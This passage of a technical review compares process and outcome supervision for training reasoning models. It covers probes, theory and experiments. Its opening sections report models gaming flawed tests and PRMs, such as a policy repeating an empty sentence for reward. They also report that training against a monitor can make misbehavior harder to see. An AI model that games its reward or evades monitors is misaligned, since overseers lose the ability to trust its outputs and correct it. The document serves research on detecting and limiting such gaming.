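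At each checkpoint, the model saw the same set of solutions and was asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The main score was the share of known exploits for which all three answers received at least a 4.

This probe score passed 0.35 at about update 124, about 40 updates before gaming reached a quarter of outputs. The score also helped predict later gaming beyond what the current rate showed. Checkpoints that gamed less than 5% of the time but had high probe scores were gaming 37% of the time 20 updates later. Those that already gamed 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%.

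When the researchers switched to complete tests, the rate of gaming fell from 40% to 3%, but the probe score barely changed. After they restored the faulty tests, frequent gaming returned within 22 updates, compared with 164 the first time. A model that stops gaming after a developer fixes the scorer may therefore still be able to exploit similar faults, and the probe can reveal this when ordinary monitoring would miss it.

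Beigi and colleagues could also read much of this information from the model's internal activations. Those signals appeared slightly earlier than the model's answers to the questions, but the researchers derived them from a checkpoint at update 200, after gaming had become frequent. To use them as a warning, a developer would need an earlier run with a similar model.

The method also needs a fixed set of known exploits, two judge models and a human audit of their grades. A high score may reflect general skill at finding flaws in tests. An instruction-tuned Llama model scored highest in a comparison across model families but gamed less than the other instruction-tuned models. Developers should therefore look for a rise in the score during training rather than rely on one fixed threshold. A policy can also game a scorer without understanding it. The probe found little such understanding in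 a 1.5-billion-parameter model, yet Tiwari and colleagues' policy of that size learned to exploit a PRM by repeating one empty sentence.

For step scores, a developer could show the policy wrong steps that the PRM is known to accept, then ask whether each step is right and whether the PRM would pass it. The published test covers only programming, so it's unclear how much warning this would give.

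A developer can put the result of such a check into the reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) does this with a signal from the model's activations that tracks shortcut-taking, and reports that it suppressed gaming more robustly than adjusting the activations while the model writes. But this also creates an incentive for the policy to evade the signal. Wang and colleagues expect such evasion if training penalizes high TRACE scores, and they cite a finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that training against a monitor of a model's reasoning can make misbehavior harder to see in that reasoning. A developer who trains on one check should therefore keep another out of the reward.

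## When to supervise the final answer instead

A developer who can't rule out that the model is gaming its step scores can reward only the final answer instead. Where an answer key exists, answer labels cost almost nothing and are usually more accurate than step labels. But an answer label doesn't show which step went wrong, and a solution that reaches the right answer by luck gets the same label as a sound one. Researchers have compared the two kinds of label since 2022, and their results differ partly because they measured different things.

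### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, with 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. The process-based version was trained to imitate the dataset's written solutions. The outcome-based version started from five worked examples, generated 96 solutions to each problem and was trained on those that reached the right answer. At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Annotators then checked 200 correctly answered problems per model for wrong steps.

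| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitating written solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Solutions with right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
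| Solutions the answer-trained reward model scored highest | Reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Under a majority vote, the outcome-based and step-supervised models got almost the same number of answers right, although the outcome-based model needed at most four tokens of labels per problem and the step-supervised model needed hundreds. The outcome-based model had more wrong steps behind its right answers, but the size of that gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. Estimates of this error rate range from 7.9% to 31.7% for the outcome-based model and from 4.8% to 18.0% for the step-supervised model.

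A reward model trained only on answers closed much of the gap in reasoning. Its predictions for individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Their process reward model also didn't isolate the effect of step labels, because it started from the weights of the answer-trained model and was trained on only 1,560 more solutions.

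Lightman and colleagues used harder problems (MATH) and far more step labels. They used reward models only to choose among solutions, not to train a policy. With up to 1,860 solutions per problem, their process reward model (PRM) chose a right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, while a reward model trained on answers did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the answer-trained model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

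Those two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They labeled the same solutions in three ways, using the large PRM's label for each step, its label for the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels came second and answer checks last, because an answer check accepts bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Answer labels therefore did worse partly because of these false positives and partly because they don't show where the error is.

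The amount of data may explain why step labels helped so much more here than in the earlier study. In the controlled comparison, a few step labels did about as well as many answer labels, and step labels did better than answer labels as their number grew. Locating the error also matters more on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains one and the label "wrong" adds little information. Neither study gave a policy much time to find a labeler's mistakes, and Uesato and colleagues trained theirs for at most five rounds.

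### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether learning from outcomes is inherently harder. In their setting, every step earns a reward, and outcome supervision reveals only the total. They fit a function that assigns a reward to each step so that its totals match the observed ones, then use those rewards as if someone had supplied them. With n solutions of H steps, the error in the predicted reward of a policy is, up to a constant, at most

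H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in some situation and how often the data contains that action there. If C stays moderate, outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision only by a polynomial factor in H. That factor can still be large, since H³ is 125 times greater for 50 steps than for ten.

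The result is surprising because errors in individual steps can cancel in the total. A function that overrates one step by 5 and underrates another by 5 still predicts the total perfectly. But if many solutions pass through the same situation, the data pairs different beginnings with different endings, and errors that cancel in one pairing will show up in another.

This argument is weaker for written reasoning because the situation at each step includes all the earlier text, so solutions that begin differently never reach the same situation. Suppose each step has two options, and the right one is chosen half the time in the data and always by the policy. If the paths meet again after every step, C is 2 for any length, but if they never meet, C is 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) for ten steps and 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) for fifty. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models that generate token by token,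 their coverage condition essentially becomes coverage of whole solutions.

### When the signal from early steps fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a much less favorable result for outcome labels. Imagine two cases that differ only in whether step t is right, with the later steps working the same way in both. Let Δ² measure how different the two cases are just after step t, and let η, between 0 and 1, be the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. The difference shrinks when later steps repair wrong work or spoil right work. To tell the two cases apart from final answers with total error ε, one needs at least

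n = (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

labeled solutions. If Δ² is 0.1, ε is small and 50 steps follow, that is about 1,900 solutions when η is 0.9, but about 560 million when η is 0.7. Sampling more rollouts from the same point helps little if their results are correlated. In a test on GSM8K, the correlation was about 0.49, so any number of rollouts carried as much information as roughly two independent ones.

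The two results differ mainly in their assumptions about coverage. Jia and colleagues assume that C is bounded, while Emadi points out that it grows exponentially with length when every step of a long process can fail. The questions differ too, as Jia and colleagues ask how well a policy's total reward can be predicted, while Emadi asks whether one can tell that a particular step was right.

This second difference matters because a step whose errors can't be detected from the answers also has little effect on them. In the 560-million case, the formula implies that getting the step right changes the chance of a right answer by at most about 0.002 percentage points. A developer who cares only about answers loses almost nothing, for now, by ignoring the step. The loss can become large as the policy improves. If 50 steps remain, each is right 80% of the time and errors are never corrected, a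 right step leads to a right answer about once in 70,000 attempts. If the later steps become 99% reliable, the same step leads to a right answer 60% of the time. Answer labels can't train the policy to get that step right until it has already improved at the later ones.

Learning from outcome rewards can be hard even when a problem is short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the paper behind the first theorem, constructs a two-step problem whose rewards depend on d unknown numbers. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs roughly d² attempts to reach a given accuracy, while one that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially in d. The paper also proves that outcome rewards require only about H times as many attempts when one fixed set of data could cover every policy under consideration,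 so the difficulty again depends on coverage.

### Whether the theory allows for wrong labels

Jia and colleagues' main theorem assumes exact rewards, while Chen and colleagues allow random rewards that are correct on average. Chen and colleagues' result therefore covers random labeling errors if their rates are known and constant, since a developer can then correct for them. Neither result covers systematic errors, because these don't average out.

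Emadi allows for false positives and false negatives in step checks, and treats a faulty check as one more stage that blurs the signal. If a labeler flips a share e of right and wrong labels alike, a share J² = (1 − 2e)² of the signal remains. With 20% of labels flipped, that share is 0.36. Almost ten reasoning steps blur the signal by the same amount when η is 0.9, and about three do when η is 0.7. By this measure, a step label that is wrong a fifth of the time can be about as informative about its step as a perfect answer label ten steps later. But the calculation holds the policy fixed, so it doesn't account for gaming during training.

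A second theorem by Jia and colleagues, on step rewards estimated from rollouts, is more relevant to gaming. They prove that maximizing the sum of the steps' chances of success can produce a bad policy. Rewarding the change in that chance from one step to the next, known as the *advantage*, preserves the best policy. If the estimates have a mean squared error of E, the loss over H steps is at most 2H√(C × E), plus any loss from imperfect training. C is 1 when the data covers every possible policy perfectly, and it grows as coverage worsens. If an empty answer makes up one in 10,000 examples and a policy could learn to write nothing else, C is at least 10,000. Even with perfect coverage, ten steps and a typical error of 0.1 give a bound of 2, which guarantees nothing when the largest possible loss is 1.

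Adding a verified answer makes the advantage much safer. Suppose the estimated chance of success is 0.4 at the start, then 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 after the first three steps, and the fourth step gives a right answer, worth 1. The rewards are +0.1, +0.4, −0.3 and +0.4, which add up to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the 0.9 is a mistake, the next step's reward cancels the error and the total stays the same. An empty answer that a PRM scores at 0.95 gains 0.55 at first, then loses 0.95 when the program finds no right answer. If training credits each step with its own reward and all later ones, mistaken estimates add noise and may slow learning, but they don't change which solutions get the highest total reward. But the total again depends only on the final answer, so the policy gets no extra reward for replacing bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

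### How false alarms grow with length

If a labeler wrongly rejects 5% of right steps, and does so independently, a correct solution of n steps contains at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Steps | Correct solutions with a false alarm | FNR that would keep this at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.2% |

Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based answer checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers. That is a high error rate for a single check, but step labels with half that error rate would reject a larger share of correct solutions with three or more steps.

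Suppose half of all fifty-step solutions are right, each of the others contains one wrong step, and the labeler also passes 20% of wrong steps. If a solution is rewarded only when every step passes, fewer than 5% of solutions are rewarded. About 83% of those are right, so the reward is fairly accurate but rare. In a GRPO group of eight, there is about a 68% chance that no solution is rewarded, in which case the policy learns nothing from that group.

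Averaging the labels avoids this but hides real errors. In a fifty-step solution, one wrong step lowers the expected share of passing steps by 1.5 points, while chance alone moves that share by about 3 points. In a ten-step solution, one wrong step lowers it by 7.5 points, and chance moves it by about 7. In practice, labeling errors also cluster on certain problems. This clustering means fewer correct solutions contain a false alarm, but a policy may get almost no reward on the affected problems.

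Emadi suggests checking the work so far at even intervals, rather than after every step. Four checks divide a fifty-step solution into stretches of ten. With η at 0.7, the number of solutions needed falls from 560 million to about 350, before allowing for errors in the checks. At a 5% error rate, only 19% of correct solutions would contain a false alarm. This is a good option if a reviewer can judge whether a partial solution is still sound, which is harder than judging a single line.

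### DeepSeek's decision

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing its reasoning model R1 and gave them up. Its 2025 report, *DeepSeek-R1*, gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is right is hard, because labels from models may be poor and labels from people don't scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the training process. DeepSeek instead rewarded right answers and proper format, using fixed rules for tasks such as mathematics.

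The company still considered PRMs useful for ranking answers and guiding a search, but not worth the resources they require in large-scale reinforcement learning. It published no figures comparing the two uses, so its decision is evidence from experience rather than from a controlled test. The company's third reason is consistent with the experiments in which policies learned to write empty answers. Later methods such as VeriGate reduce that risk but still need a source of step scores.

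### Learning to judge steps from answer labels

A model may learn to score steps without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge other models' solutions. For each solution, the judge writes out its thoughts, marks each step right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, and GRPO applies it to the whole response. The step marks don't directly affect the reward, but a judge that checks the steps carefully should predict the outcome better.

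With 3,200 labeled solutions, this method (TIPS) raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model's F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. A 72-billion-parameter PRM trained on rollouts and a judge's labels scored 78.3. Two earlier methods that also learn from answers scored 45.3 and 41.5, even with 197,000 solutions. The written thoughts seem to explain the difference. When a related model output only the labels, training improved its F1 by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it wrote out its thoughts.

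The researchers also derive a lower bound on how much the thoughts reveal about the steps. Let Z be the thoughts, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome and R what the model represents before it starts thinking. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

where I is shared information, H is uncertainty and H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty that comes from the judge's error rate. The bound is high when the outcome is hard to guess at first, the judge usually predicts it correctly, and the steps largely determine it. But a right-or-wrong outcome contains at most one bit, so the bound can never exceed one bit. Thoughts that said only "this solution is wrong" could satisfy it without locating the error. The evidence that the judge learns to locate errors comes from the experiments.

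Those experiments also show when the method fails. As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained, it kept getting better at predicting outcomes, but its step judgments peaked early and then got worse. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. On multi-turn tool-use tasks, the average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points, perhaps because models often fail these tasks by omitting an action rather than taking a wrong step.

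TIPS needs so few labels that it probably draws out an ability the model already has. It also did little to help the judge choose among eight candidate answers. The judge picked a right one 73.3% of the time after training, compared with 72.8% before. The reward also doesn't encourage the judge to flag a wrong step in a solution whose answer is right.

### When a right answer isn't enough

Some tasks have no final answer to check. A proof doesn't end in a number that a program can compare with a key, and a legal argument may have no single right conclusion. In other tasks, the answer is of little use without sound steps. Uesato and colleagues give the examples of a tutor, whose explanation matters as much as the result, and a question-answering system, whose users can't rely on an answer without seeing its sources. More answer labels don't help with these tasks, because a right answer reached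 by bad reasoning is still labeled correct.

They also raise a safety argument. If an assistant's reward is its users' overall satisfaction, training could favor steering users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, later changes in users' preferences don't affect that action's reward, so training doesn't favor causing those changes. Training can still favor actions written to please the person rating them.

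Step supervision also requires someone who can recognize a good step. Power use and area are enough to score a computer chip's layout, but judging each design decision takes an expert. That expert may give a low rating to an unfamiliar decision that improves the layout's score.

### Conditions that favor each choice

Answer labels are the better choice when a reliable check exists, the policy solves at least some of its problems, and the steps matter only as a way to reach the answer. They carry less signal about earlier steps, but their low price can make up for much of that loss. If k answer labels cost as much as one step label, Emadi's measure favors answer labels for a step d steps before the end when k × η^d is greater than J². With 20% of step labels flipped at random and η at 0.9, answer labels at the same price as step labels are better only up to nine steps from the end. If 100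 answer labels cost as much as one step label, they are better up to 53 steps from the end, or up to 15 if η is 0.7. These figures are rough because they treat Emadi's limits as exact. Systematic errors in the step labels would favor answer labels further.

Step labels are worth using when no one can check the answer, when bad reasoning behind a right answer would do harm, or when almost every attempt fails and answer labels don't distinguish between failures. They are safest for choosing among finished solutions or filtering training data, where the policy has little chance to adapt to the labeler. If the policy must train on them for long, the solutions should be short or involve few checks, and a verified answer should limit how much reward a mistaken step score can add. Where no verified answer exists, people have to keep auditing the policy's new steps, and the developer should stop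 training if the audits show that the labeler is accepting more wrong steps.
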